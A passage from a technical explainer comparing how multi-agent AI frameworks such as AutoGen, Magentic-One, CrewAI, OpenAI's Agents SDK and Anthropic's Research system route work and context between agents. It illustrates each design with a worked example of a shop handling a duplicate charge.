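| 3 | Delivery agent | The customer's message, the charge records and the refund confirmation | Looks up the shipment; the tool's output becomes its message: "Arrives Friday." |
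| 4 | Reply agent | The whole conversation | Writes the reply and ends the chat |

In AutoGen, the word "pending" reaches the refund agent because the standard agent returns a tool's raw output as its response by default, and the team broadcasts that response. Under `create_supervisor`, the billing agent left the word out of its report. An AutoGen agent can also leave it out if the developer turns on `reflect_on_tool_use`, which makes the agent write up the tool's output in its own words.

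The refund still goes wrong in this run because the refund agent has the fact in its context but doesn't act on it. A LangGraph main agent that had received the same record could have written "Wait until charge 1042 settles" in its task message. The selector's model also receives the record, but it can only give the refund agent a turn or withhold one, so the refund agent has to infer what to do from the conversation.

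The order of turns matters even more. If the model picks the refund agent first, that agent sees only the customer's complaint and may pay based on that alone, which would be the same mistake as the analyst's early calculation. A transition graph can require the billing agent to speak immediately before the refund agent, but it checks only who spoke, so it would also allow a refund after a failed lookup.

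A candidate function can check message content, so the shop could write one that offers the refund agent only after a billing message shows two settled charges. While charge 1042 is pending, the function would leave the refund agent out, and the reply agent could explain that the second charge may disappear by itself. Control over turns can thus prevent a bad payment if code exercises that control and reads the raw record. However, once the refund agent has the turn, the function cannot affect how much it pays.

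As with LangGraph's `full_history` setting, sharing everything gives every agent more to read, and here it also lengthens the selector's prompt. Only one agent speaks at a time, so the delivery lookup can't run alongside the billing check as it did in the subagents pattern.

### Magentic-One adds a plan and a progress record

AutoGen includes a stronger group-chat orchestrator, Magentic-One, as `MagenticOneGroupChat`. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Microsoft says the version in Agent Framework has the same architecture as group chat, with a much more powerful manager that plans.

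The manager keeps two records. The task ledger contains the facts it has about the job and a plan for completing it. The progress ledger contains the manager's answers to five questions, which it updates every round:

- Has the team satisfied the request?
- Is the team going round in a loop?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should speak next?
- What instruction or question should that agent receive?

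The manager begins a run by writing the task ledger. If the developer has turned on plan review, a person then approves the plan or asks for changes. In each round, the manager fills in the progress ledger and sends its instruction to the agent it has named. The agent does its work and reports to the shared conversation. When the manager judges that the team has satisfied the request, it writes the final answer.

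Software counts consecutive rounds without progress. When the count exceeds a limit, the manager resets the team and makes a new plan. AutoGen's version sets the limit at three stalls by default and allows 20 turns in total. Microsoft's example for Agent Framework allows three stalls, ten rounds and two resets. If the shop's billing lookup returned the same error round after round, the count would rise until the manager had to replan. The manager might then get the delivery date first and tell the customer the refund will take longer.

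Magentic-One's manager controls more than `SelectorGroupChat` does. It chooses the speaker, tells that agent what to do, decides when to stop, and writes the answer. In the double-charge case, it could read "pending" in the billing record and leave the refund out of its next instruction. If its model names an agent that isn't on the team, AutoGen's version of Magentic-One raises an error, whereas `SelectorGroupChat` eventually falls back on a default speaker.

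Software counts the stalls, but the manager's model decides what counts as progress, so stall detection depends on the model answering the progress questions correctly. Repeated errors are easy to recognise, but a mistaken refund for a pending charge looks like progress because the refund agent reports success and the request seems closer to completion. A reset can't recover money that has left the account, and if the new plan doesn't mention the earlier refund, the team might pay it again.

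The original 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because they came from a team of four highly specialised agents designed for a specific set of tasks. Agent Framework lets developers supply any agents, and Microsoft states that performance outside the original design is untested. The results therefore don't show whether a Magentic manager would handle the shop's refunds better than a selector function. Wider evidence on whether teams of agents fail less often under central control comes later.

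### AutoGen's successors

Several codebases now carry on the design:

| Codebase | Status | Group chat |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Maintenance mode | `SelectorGroupChat` and `MagenticOneGroupChat` |
| AG2 Classic | Maintenance mode | The original `GroupChat` and `GroupChatManager` |
| AG2 1.0 and later | AG2's current version | A new package, separate from AG2 Classic |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Microsoft's current framework | Group chat and Magentic orchestration |

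AutoGen entered maintenance mode on October 2, 2025, according to *What Is AutoGen*, a page by the data-management company Atlan. Around that time, Microsoft promised to continue bug fixes and security patches, VentureBeat reported in *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now describes it as community managed and sends new users to Agent Framework. A company that still runs AutoGen should therefore find out who will patch it.

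Two of AutoGen's original creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, run AG2, which isn't a Microsoft product. The original group chat belongs to AG2 Classic, which AG2 has also put in maintenance mode, so developers who want a version under active development have to migrate in either case.

Microsoft's core AutoGen team built Agent Framework with the team behind Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library for AI applications. Microsoft launched it in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and it became generally available on April 3, 2026, according to Atlan. On July 8, Microsoft declared the group chat and Magentic patterns stable in both Python and .NET, Microsoft's development platform, in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

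Like the old group chat, Microsoft's new one has a central orchestrator, and every agent sees the full conversation history. Each agent now has its own session, which stores a copy of the conversation, and the orchestrator broadcasts every response to keep the copies the same. The agents don't share a single session because different types of agent may store their context differently.

The orchestrator has changed more. It can be a function that picks a speaker or a full agent with its own instructions and tools. In Microsoft's example, the agent's instructions are to start with a researcher, continue with a writer, and finish only after both have contributed. Unlike the selector in AutoGen, this agent can decide that the job is finished, and a message limit ends the chat if it doesn't. Microsoft's migration guide still lists `SelectorGroupChat` as in development, but the orchestrator agent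 already uses a model to choose speakers, as `SelectorGroupChat` does in AutoGen.

Agent Framework can also change what the agents share. An AutoGen agent makes one round of tool calls by default and returns the output, while an Agent Framework agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer. In Agent Framework, the shop's billing agent would normally finish with a written report. If the other agents receive only that report, the word "pending" can get lost again, even though they still see the whole shared conversation.

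The Magentic pattern keeps the ledgers, the stall count and the replanning. In .NET, the workflow pauses for a person to approve the plan unless the developer turns this off, while in Python the developer has to turn it on. A team that moves from .NET to Python and relies on the defaults would lose this review.

In Magentic, the agents other than the manager choose their own tool calls, and the developer sets the limits on rounds. The developer can also mark a tool as requiring approval, which pauses the workflow until a person reviews the call. Microsoft's claim in the July post that "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call" is therefore too strong.

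Developers who want to control which messages each agent reads, as well as when it speaks, can use Agent Framework's workflows instead of its group chat. AutoGen's `GraphFlow` fixed the order in which agents ran but still broadcast their messages to all of them. Microsoft explains that data in a workflow travels only along the connections the developer has drawn, and that a nested workflow keeps its own state. The shop could send the raw charge records to the refund agent and only the order number to the delivery agent. A workflow can also pause for a person's answer and save checkpoints to resume from. AutoGen could save a team's state too, but Microsoft advised developers to do so only when the team wasn't running.

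## Does the manager of a CrewAI hierarchical crew direct the work?

The manager directs the work within each task, but it doesn't choose the tasks. CrewAI's code goes through the developer's list of tasks and gives them to the manager one at a time. The manager chooses which agent helps with each task, writes the agent's instructions and judges the result. By contrast, the manager in Magentic-One writes its own plan and changes it when the work stalls.

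CrewAI's documentation describes the manager's job more broadly than what the manager does in practice. The difference has led to a critical article and many complaints on the company's user forum.

### Crews, tasks and processes

A crew is a group of agents with a list of tasks. The developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a backstory. Real Python's *Coordinating Teams of AI Agents with CrewAI in Python* describes the role as what the agent is, the goal as what it tries to accomplish, and the backstory as context that shapes its answers. Each task has a description and an expected output, and the developer can assign it to a particular agent. The shop might write a task with the description "Check order 7731 for a duplicate charge" and the expected output "every charge and its status".

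CrewAI's *Processes* describes two ways to run a crew's list of tasks. In the sequential process, which is the default, code runs the tasks in order and passes each output to the next task as context. In the hierarchical process, a manager plans, delegates and reviews the work. CrewAI states that "tasks are not pre-assigned" and that the manager allocates them according to the agents' capabilities.

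According to CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process*, the manager also checks that results meet the required standards. But developers still have to supply the list of tasks, and the document adds that "tasks follow a logical order" despite the hierarchy. It doesn't explain who sets this order or whether the manager may skip a task.

Developers can set up a manager in two ways. They can name a model in the `manager_llm` setting, and CrewAI builds a manager around it with a ready-made role, goal and backstory. Or they can write their own manager and pass it in as `manager_agent`, as CrewAI's *Custom Manager Agent* shows.

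### How the manager delegates

The manager has two special tools, one for delegating work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. CrewAI's *Collaboration* lists three text fields for each: the task or question, the context, and the coworker's name. In the forum thread *Does hierarchical process even work?*, a member who had read the source code explained the rest of the mechanism. A delegation goes like this:

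1. CrewAI gives the manager both tools for the current task and lists the available coworkers in the tools' descriptions.
2. The manager's model calls one of the tools and fills in the three fields.
3. The runtime looks for a coworker with that name. If it finds none, it returns an error with the valid names.
4. If it finds one, it creates a temporary task from the manager's text and runs the coworker on it.
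5. The coworker's result goes back to the manager, which can delegate again, ask a question or finish the task.

The coworker therefore works from the manager's two pieces of text and its own role, goal, backstory and tools. It doesn't receive the manager's conversation, so it depends on the manager's wording as much as a worker in LangChain's subagents pattern does.

The promised validation happens in step 5, when the manager's model reads the result and decides whether it is good enough, usually based only on what the coworker wrote.

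### Who decides which tasks run

Users' reports consistently suggest that every task on the list runs. One member of the same thread had a crew with one task to work out what the user wanted and another to solve a math problem. When the user typed "hello", the manager went on to the second task and asked which calculation to perform.

*Manager agent is not delegating the tasks appropriately* describes a crew of four agents that list products, add them to a cart, search for the best price, and bill the cart. The manager was supposed to pick a task based on the user's request, but it always ran all four in order. In such a crew, a customer who only wants to see the products could also be billed.

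A crew that its builder considered a success shows the same pattern. In *Manager agent delegates task to wrong agent in a hierarchical process*, a forum member describes building a support crew with a technical task and a billing task. Each task's instructions were to solve the problem if it was relevant and otherwise to say that it wasn't. A customer with a dead modem received the answer "Not a billing issue. Check power outlet, adapter, and cord." The billing task had evidently run, and the manager had left that task's result in the reply.

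The decisions therefore seem to divide as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are on the list, and in what order | The developer |
| Which coworker helps with a task | The manager's model, from the names its tool accepts |
| What the coworker receives | The manager's model |
| Whether to delegate the same work again | The manager's model, but only during the current task |
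| Whether to skip a task | Nobody during the run, although the manager can finish a task without calling a coworker |

The longer the task list, the less the manager controls. In CrewAI's example of a custom manager, a researcher and a writer share one broad task, to come up with five article ideas and write a paragraph on each. The developer assigned the task to neither agent, so the manager can decide who works first and who works again. Splitting the job into five assigned tasks would have made most of these decisions in advance.

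### A test with support tickets

The most detailed criticism is Partha Sarkar's 2025 article in Towards Data Science, *Why CrewAI’s Manager-Worker Architecture Fails*. Sarkar built a support crew on GPT-4o with a triage agent, a technical agent and a billing agent, each with one task. Sarkar did not say which version of CrewAI the crew used.

Sarkar first tested CrewAI's automatically created manager by asking why a laptop was overheating. The triage agent classified the ticket as technical, and the technical agent gave good advice. The billing task still ran, and the crew's final answer included doubt about why the customer had raised overheating as a billing concern. A second ticket mentioned both the laptop and a double charge. Both specialists answered, but the customer received only the billing answer because the billing task came last.

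Sarkar concluded that the manager doesn't coordinate anything and that CrewAI runs the tasks in sequence. That seems right about the order of tasks, and CrewAI's documentation gave good reason to expect more from the manager. But this doesn't show that the manager has no control within a task, and Sarkar's own fix relies on that control.

The fix was a custom manager with step-by-step instructions. They told it to get the ticket's category first, call only the relevant specialists, combine their answers and then stop. Sarkar warned that the wording took some experimentation, and that a general prompt like the one in CrewAI's documentation would fail in the same way as the automatic manager. Sarkar recorded these times and costs, with usage measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process:

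| Ticket | Manager | Specialists called | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop overheating | Custom | Technical | 24 s | 10,000 |
| Charged twice | Custom | Billing | 16 s | 7,700 |
| Both problems | Automatic | Both | 38 s | 15,759 |
| Both problems | Custom | Both | 38 s | 20,000 |
| Wrong invoice after a system glitch | Custom | Both | 24 s | 12,000 |

The custom manager called the right specialists each time, and its reply to the mixed ticket covered both problems. Sarkar also says it saved a large number of tokens, but on the only ticket with figures for both managers, it used about 27% more. Sarkar describes only one run per ticket, so the results don't show how often the instructions work.

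Sarkar's crew still had the same three tasks on its list, so the manager most likely skipped a specialist by finishing the unneeded task without delegating it. If so, the fix depends on the model following its instructions on every task, because CrewAI's code still doesn't branch.

The reply about the double charge has a more serious problem, which Sarkar doesn't mention. The crew told the customer that the billing agent had found two identical charges, started a refund and added a goodwill credit, but the agents in Sarkar's published code have no tools, so none of them could read an account or move money. A manager that only reads reports can't detect an invented refund, and this one passed it on. Sarkar rated the output as good. The modem crew on the forum, which also had no tools, told another customer that the company had suspended their service over an unpaid bill.

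### Failed delegations and loops

Other complaints concern the delegation tools. *Hierarchical Process - Manager Cannot Delegate Issue* describes a user's crew with a project manager, a writer and a reviewer. The manager tried to delegate to `report_writer`, but the tool rejected the name and listed the manager itself as the only valid option. The manager kept trying until the run timed out.

According to a later reply, the cause is a CrewAI bug: the framework fails to fill in the list of coworkers when developers define the crew in configuration files. The reply cites GitHub issue 4783, which includes a way to reproduce the bug and a proposed patch. The user's configuration may also have contributed. The user assigned the only task to the manager, which would explain the list if CrewAI builds it from the agent assigned to the task. The user also told the manager to use the name `report_writer`,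 but that agent's role was "Content Writer" and CrewAI identifies coworkers by role.

CrewAI's examples make such mistakes easier. The *Collaboration* page includes a hierarchical crew that lists the manager among the ordinary agents, assigns the task to it, and also sets `manager_llm`, which creates a second manager. The forum member who explained the source code advises against listing the manager with the workers, and the user who wrote the modem crew got it to work partly by removing the manager's own task.

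Sometimes the manager's model gets the format of the call wrong. One user in *Does hierarchical process even work?* saw the manager put a data object in a field that required plain text. Another saw the manager repeatedly simplify its request after validation errors, even though the wording wasn't the problem. With a larger model, the crew ran much faster and gave better results, but the errors continued.

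Loops have other causes too. *Hierarchical process in CrewAI in 2025* reports that the manager kept a discussion going until the program crashed. CrewAI warns that agents can delegate back and forth indefinitely, and recommends letting only the manager delegate. Delegation is now off by default for other agents, and developers can limit the number of steps an agent takes.

Running tasks in parallel isn't a reliable way to save time either. In *Async Execution Slowing Down Hierarchical CrewAI Setup*, a crew with five workers took about a minute when it ran its tasks in order. When the user turned on asynchronous execution, the crew still hadn't finished after 20 minutes.

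### The double charge in a hierarchical crew

Suppose the shop lists four tasks: check for a duplicate charge, refund any duplicate, find the delivery date, and write the reply. It assigns none of them to an agent, and each task's description includes the customer's message. As before, charge 1041 has settled and charge 1042 is pending. This trace assumes that later tasks receive only the manager's answers to earlier ones.

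| Step | Task | Agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check charges | Manager | The task | Tries to delegate to "Billing Department" |
| 2 | Check charges | Manager | The task and an error that lists the billing, refund and delivery agents | Delegates "Look for a duplicate charge on order 7731" to the billing agent |
| 3 | Check charges | Billing agent | The manager's request and context | Reports two $60 charges: 1041, settled, and 1042, a pending duplicate |
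| 4 | Check charges | Manager | The task, the error and the billing report | Finishes with "Charge 1042 is a $60 duplicate" |
| 5 | Refund duplicate | Manager | The task and the first answer | Delegates "Refund $60 for charge 1042" to the refund agent |
| 6 | Refund duplicate | Refund agent | The manager's request and context | Pays out $60 and reports the refund |
| 7 | Refund duplicate | Manager | The task, the first answer and the refund report | Finishes with "Refunded $60" |
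| 8 | Find delivery date | Manager | The task and the first two answers | Asks the delivery agent, which reports "Arrives Friday", and finishes with that date |
| 9 | Write reply | Manager | The task and the three answers | Writes the reply without delegating |

The wrong name in step 1 adds one model call, provided the list in the error is correct. If the list contained only the manager, as in the forum report, the billing check could never start.

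This time the billing agent reported that charge 1042 was pending, but the manager left that out in step 4. The shop could reduce this risk by adding each charge's status to the first task's expected output, much like a fixed report format in Deep Agents.

The refund task would still run for a customer who asks only for a delivery date. The manager should finish it by stating that there is nothing to refund, but the "hello" example shows that a model may try to carry out a task that doesn't apply.

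### Later changes and the alternative of flows

CrewAI's description of the manager has hardly changed. In July 2026, CrewAI still wrote on the project's GitHub front page that the manager coordinates "the planning and execution of tasks". One forum user found the hierarchical process much better in version 0.114.0 but didn't test what had improved. CrewAI's *Changelog* lists no change to the hierarchical process between late June and September 9, 2026, when CrewAI released version 1.15.21. But version 1.15.9, from July, stopped reporting failed tool calls as successes, which should make some errors easier to notice.

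For developers who need precise control, CrewAI offers flows, programs in which code determines what runs next and can branch on earlier results. A forum member used one to rebuild the support crew in *Manager agent delegates task to wrong agent in a hierarchical process*. In the new version, a model reads the ticket and lists the relevant specialists. Code then calls only those specialists, if any, and another agent writes the reply from their answers.

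When the model names a specialist that doesn't exist, the code prints an error and continues, so the customer may receive an incomplete answer. Each specialist also receives only the ticket. Before using the design for refunds, the shop would have to run the billing check first and pass its result to the refund agent.

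## Who is in charge after one agent hands a conversation to another?

The agent that receives the conversation is in charge until it answers the user or hands the conversation on again. The agent that made the handoff gets no result back and has no influence over the reply. Handoff is one of two patterns in the OpenAI Agents SDK. In the other, called agents as tools, a manager calls specialists and writes the answer itself, much as a CrewAI manager collects its coworkers' results.

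OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to choose between the two patterns by deciding which agent should be responsible for the final answer. Both patterns can use the same agents with the same tools, so readers can't tell which agent is in charge from a list of a program's agents.

| | Handoff | Agent as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the user | The specialist | The manager |
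| What the specialist receives by default | The whole conversation | A request that the manager's model writes |
| What happens when the specialist finishes | The run ends | The manager gets the result and continues |

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives examples of a manager and a handoff. The manager receives a request to translate "hello" into Spanish, French and Italian, calls an agent for each language and combines the results. In the handoff, a triage agent reads a question about a delivery and passes the conversation to an order management agent, which answers the customer directly.

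### How a handoff works

The SDK presents each handoff to the model as a tool. If the developer has listed a refund agent, the model is given a tool called `transfer_to_refund_agent`, named like the transfer tools in LangGraph's `create_supervisor`. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the usual agent loop, except that when the model calls a handoff, the runtime makes the receiving agent the current agent and continues the loop with that agent's model. The run ends when the current agent writes an answer without calling any tool.

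The loop keeps track of only one current agent. LangGraph's supervisor gets control back through a fixed edge, but the SDK has no such edge. OpenAI's guide calls a handoff a "one way transfer". A developer can give the specialist a handoff back to the triage agent, but control returns only if the specialist's model calls it. Two agents that can transfer to each other might also pass a request back and forth until the run exceeds its maximum number of turns and the runtime stops it with an error.

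### The double charge with handoffs

Suppose the shop has a triage agent that can hand off to the billing, refund and delivery agents. The billing agent can hand off to the refund and delivery agents, the refund agent can hand off only to the delivery agent, and the delivery agent cannot hand off. The customer again asks for a refund and a delivery date for order 7731. Each agent in the table also sees its own instructions and tools.

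| Step | Current agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage agent | The customer's message | Hands off to the billing agent |
| 2 | Billing agent | The customer's message and the first handoff | Looks up the charges (1041, settled; 1042, pending) and hands off to the refund agent |
| 3 | Refund agent | All of the above, including the charge records | Pays nothing, because charge 1042 is pending, and hands off to the delivery agent |
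| 4 | Delivery agent | The whole history | Looks up the shipment and writes the reply |

The word "pending" reaches the refund agent because the SDK passes on tool results along with the messages. The agent could still overlook it and pay out, as in AutoGen's group chat. But if it notices, it can explain the delay to the customer directly, whereas the refund agent in the group chat depended on a separate reply agent.

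Letting an agent answer the customer directly also creates a new risk that the run will end before every request is handled. If the refund agent writes "Your second charge is still pending, so please wait a few days" instead of making another handoff, the run ends at step 3 and the customer never gets the delivery date. The triage agent read both requests at the start, but neither it nor any other agent gets a turn to catch the omission.

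Even when the run goes well, the delivery agent has to explain a billing matter. It has the charge records in its context, but its instructions are about parcels. The shop would need to add its rules for explaining pending charges to the instructions of every agent that might answer last.

### The double charge with a manager

In the agents-as-tools pattern, the developer turns the three specialists into tools with `as_tool()` and gives them to a manager. The run then goes much as it did in LangChain's subagents pattern, and the billing agent can still leave the word "pending" out of its report.

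Unlike the triage agent, the manager writes the final reply. It has both of the customer's requests in its context at that point, so it can check that it has answered them.

OpenAI's guide recommends the manager pattern when only one agent should control the work and have access to the user. The manager stays in control and keeps the conversation, but its specialists see less of the conversation than they would after a handoff. The guide's statement that the manager delegates "instead of losing context or control" is therefore only partly true of context.

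Developers can also combine the patterns. The shop's triage agent could hand the conversation to a billing agent that has the delivery agent as a tool. The billing agent would then be responsible for the answer and could get the delivery date without handing the conversation over.

### Who chooses the route

The developer decides which handoffs each agent has, and the current agent's model chooses among them. The handoff lists form a graph, with agents as nodes and handoffs as edges, which the developer writes one agent at a time. OpenAI's guide nevertheless contrasts the SDK with frameworks that make developers define the whole graph in advance.

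The lists above let the triage agent send the customer straight to the refund agent, which would then see only the complaint. Removing that handoff forces every refund to go through the billing agent, but the billing agent could still hand off the customer without looking up the charges.

OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the SDK's Python documentation, describes a setting, `is_enabled`, that allows a stricter rule. It can be a function that turns a handoff on or off during the run. The billing tool could save each charge's status in the application's own data, and the function could enable the refund handoff only when the duplicate charge has settled. This works much like AutoGen's candidate function, and it likewise doesn't control how much the refund agent then pays.

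Code can also choose which agent receives the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an ordinary handoff in the TypeScript version of the SDK always leads to one particular agent, so the model needs a separate handoff for each specialist. A custom handoff can instead run the developer's code at the moment of transfer to pick the agent. The shop's billing agent could then have a single "next step" tool, with code that reads the charge status and picks the refund agent or the delivery agent.

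When the model does choose, it relies on the tools' names and descriptions. By default, the SDK takes a handoff's description from the receiving agent, so the triage and billing agents would see the same text for the refund agent. The developer can override the description for a single handoff. The equivalent feature in Microsoft Agent Framework attaches a reason to each route. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a returns agent can escalate to a fraud agent. The model uses the reason for that route to decide when to escalate, so the returns agent's instructions don't need to cover it.

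### Who receives the customer's next message

Each run of the SDK handles one user message. When the user writes again, the application starts a new run and has to specify which agent goes first. The first run begins with the triage agent, but later runs may bypass it.

In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a triage agent routes homework questions to a history tutor or a math tutor, and the program prints the name of the last active agent. OpenAI's *Results* suggests storing that agent and reusing it for the next message, for instance when a triage agent has handed the user to an agent that speaks their language. OpenAI's *Results and state* gives the same advice for cases where the specialist should stay in control.

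Saving the conversation doesn't automatically keep the last active agent in charge. The SDK's sessions store the message history and reload it before each run. But in *Sessions and agent handovers approach*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Mark describes an application that used sessions and still sent every new message to the router agent first. Mark fixed this with a little code that looked up the last active agent in the earlier conversation and started the next run with it.

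Frameworks differ in which agent is in charge after a handoff. In Microsoft's framework, each new message returns to the triage agent unless the developer turns on a setting called `EnableReturnToPrevious`. In Docker's framework, the `transfer_task` tool delegates part of a job and collects the result, while the `handoff` tool gives another agent the rest of the session.

Either choice can cause problems. Suppose the delivery agent answered last, and the customer then asks, "Has the second charge gone yet?" If the application reuses the last agent, the question goes to the delivery agent, which can't look up charges or hand off to an agent that can. If every message starts with the triage agent, it can send the question to billing, but it also has to interpret short replies such as "Friday doesn't suit me" and route them back to delivery. The shop could reuse the last agent and give each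 specialist a handoff back to triage. This works if the specialist recognises that a question is outside its job.

### What the next agent sees

By default, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history. To change this, the developer supplies an `input_filter`, a function that returns the version of the history the next agent receives. The function takes the history in three parts: what existed before the run, what the agents added before the current turn, and what the current turn added, including the handoff itself.

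The filter is ordinary code, so it can hide information more reliably than an instruction can, but it can also hide too much. The SDK includes a ready-made filter, `remove_all_tools`, that deletes tool calls and their results from the history. If the shop used it on the handoff to the refund agent, that agent would not see the charge records. Because the billing agent handed off without writing any text, the refund agent's only evidence of a duplicate charge would be the customer's claim.

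OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* lists a fix to the same filter, `remove_all_tools`, in version 0.13.0, from March 2026. The filter had been leaving some items behind, including items from tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services. A developer who used it to keep customer data from the next agent might therefore have let some of that data through.

The developer can also set one filter for all handoffs, which applies to any handoff without its own. Another kind of filter edits the input just before every model call, whether or not a handoff has taken place. OpenAI's sample filter of this kind keeps only the last five items. In the double-charge run, the history has nine items by the time the delivery agent takes over: the customer's message, the charge lookup and its result, and two items for each of the three handoffs. The sample filter would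 remove the customer's message, so the delivery agent wouldn't receive the question it was supposed to answer.

These filters are easiest to rely on when the application stores the history itself. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, and the application then sends only the new message. *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, the release notes for a version from April 2026, lists a fix that protects handoffs in such conversations from "unsupported history rewrites". A shop that uses a filter to hide payment details should test it again before moving its conversations to OpenAI's servers.

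### Nested history

The SDK can also pass on the conversation as nested handoff history. The runtime packs the earlier transcript into a single message, labeled as the conversation so far, instead of giving the next agent the original messages one by one. Code does this packing, so no model decides which facts to keep, and the word "pending" should survive.

The new message has the assistant role, which normally marks the model's own output. The refund agent therefore receives the customer's request as a quotation inside an assistant message rather than as a user message. A model might give the request less weight in that form, or it might handle the single recap better than a long exchange with several agents.

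OpenAI has changed its mind about the default:

| Version | Release date | What the next agent receives by default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.1 | November 13, 2025 | The original messages |
| 0.6.0 | November 18, 2025 | One message containing the transcript |
| 0.7.0 | January 23, 2026 | The original messages |

The dates come from OpenAI's release list for the package (2026). When OpenAI introduced the nested format as the default, it said it had evaluated the change and thought it worked better, but recommended that developers test their agents before upgrading. Nine weeks later it made the format opt-in. The release notes, *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, tell developers who still want the nested format to set `nest_handoff_history` to `True`. Code comments in OpenAI's *Run Config* say the option is off "while we stabilize nested handoffs", but don't describe what was unstable.

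The changelog lists no further change to this default up to version 0.13.0, and OpenAI's documentation from the same period still describes nested history as an opt-in beta. The SDK has since reached version 0.26.0, released on November 24, 2026. Developers who depend on either format should set the option explicitly, since the default may have changed.

Those two releases changed what an agent saw after a handoff, even if the developer hadn't changed any code. After an upgrade from 0.5.1 to 0.6.0, every receiving agent got its context in a new form. A custom filter on the handoff would have prevented this, because it takes precedence over the nested format. Developers can also keep the nested format and replace the built-in packing with their own function.

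### The label on a handoff

A handoff can also carry a small set of data that the model fills in when it makes the transfer. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent sends a customer to the refund agent with the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high". The developer's code receives these values and can log or save them before the refund agent starts.

This data doesn't replace the conversation history that the next agent receives, and it doesn't affect where the handoff goes. A handoff to the refund agent with the reason "delivery_question" would still go to the refund agent. That agent will probably see the reason too, because the default history includes the handoff call and the data in it.

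The label is a guess by the triage agent's model, which wrote "duplicate_charge" before anyone had looked up the charges. The SDK can check the data's format, such as whether the reason is text, but not whether the reason is correct. The label is useful for sorting conversations or finding out later why a transfer happened, but it is not a reliable basis for code that approves refunds. For facts the application already has, such as an account number, OpenAI advises developers to use the run context, data the application supplies to its own code, instead of asking the model to write them again.

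### Swarm and langgraph-swarm

The Agents SDK grew out of Swarm, an OpenAI research project in which a function could trigger a handoff by returning another agent. OpenAI replaced Swarm with the SDK in March 2025, as Willison reported in *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025).

LangChain's langgraph-swarm package provides a similar design for LangGraph. The developer gives each agent transfer tools for the agents it may hand off to, and chooses which agent starts. There is no supervisor. In the shop, the billing agent could pass the conversation directly to the refund agent, whereas under `create_supervisor` the supervisor would get a turn between them.

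langgraph-swarm differs from the Agents SDK mainly in where it keeps track of the active agent. It stores that agent's name in the shared state and updates it with each transfer. When the user writes again, the graph reads the name and starts the same agent. This works only if the developer has LangGraph save the state between messages. Otherwise, the graph goes back to the default agent. In the Agents SDK, the application has to store the last agent itself, as Mark found.

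Despite the name, a swarm normally has one active agent at a time. It is decentralised because whichever agent has the conversation chooses the next one. The developer still uses the transfer tools to control which handoffs are possible.

### OpenAI's newer alternative

OpenAI now also offers a more centralised design outside the SDK. *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature for its GPT-5.6 models in which a root agent creates subagents during the run, gives them tasks and writes the final answer. The root agent can send a subagent more information, assign it further work or interrupt it. An agent that hands off a conversation can do none of these things, because it is no longer active.

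With this feature, the root agent's model decides which subagents to create, and the developer doesn't write any routes. Subagents can create other subagents. By default, three can work at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total. Every subagent has access to all the tools in the request, so one created to find a delivery date could also call the shop's refund tool.

OpenAI still recommends the Agents SDK to developers who want to control the agent loop and handoffs in their own application. For long jobs, it offers the Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the agent and coordinates any other agents it needs.

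## How do lead agents direct subagents in published research systems?

In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent directs its subagents by writing a task for each one, much as the root agent does in OpenAI's newer design. The subagents search separately and return short findings, which the lead agent combines into an answer. In 2026, Anthropic used much larger teams of agents to write two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. In those projects, shared software handled much of the tracking of which agent was doing what.

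### The Research system

Research is a feature of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It answers complex questions by searching the web and other services, such as Google Workspace. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, explains the design, and Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes much of the explanation. A run goes like this:

1. The lead agent works out an approach to the user's question and saves its plan to memory, a store outside its context.
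2. It splits the question into subtasks and writes a description of each.
3. It starts several subagents at once, usually three to five.
4. Each subagent searches in its own loop, with its own context, and returns a condensed version of what it found.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research.
6. A citation agent links the claims in the report to their sources, and the user receives the result.

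The lead agent saved its plan because the runtime cut off its context at 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan during a long job.

Separate contexts also let the team read more than a single agent could. Five subagents with 200,000-token contexts can hold a million tokens between them, while the lead agent reads only their findings. The drawback, as in LangChain's subagents pattern, is that the lead agent can't see what a subagent left out.

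Anthropic's human testers found that early agents often chose content farms, websites designed to rank highly in search results, over better sources such as academic PDFs. A claim from a content farm can look as solid as one from a journal once a subagent has condensed it. Anthropic therefore added advice on judging sources to the prompts so that the agents would avoid content farms.

Duplicate work by subagents does less harm in research than in the online shop, where paying the same refund twice loses money. Two research subagents that read the same web page only waste some tokens.

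### What goes into a task description

According to the passages Willison quotes, a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. One of Anthropic's examples asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. There are about 70 such companies, so a lead agent might give 14 to each of five subagents. An invented description for one of them could contain:

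| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find every current board member of the 14 companies listed below |
| Output format | One line per person, with the company, the name and the page where you found it |
| Tools and sources | Search for each company's latest filing to shareholders, and use news articles only if there is no filing |
| Boundaries | Leave out former directors and companies not on this list, which other subagents are covering |

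If the lead agent leaves out the boundaries, two subagents might research the same company while none covers another company. If it leaves out the output format, it might receive reports in different layouts, some without sources for the citation agent to use. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system answered the board-member question correctly, while a single agent searched too slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

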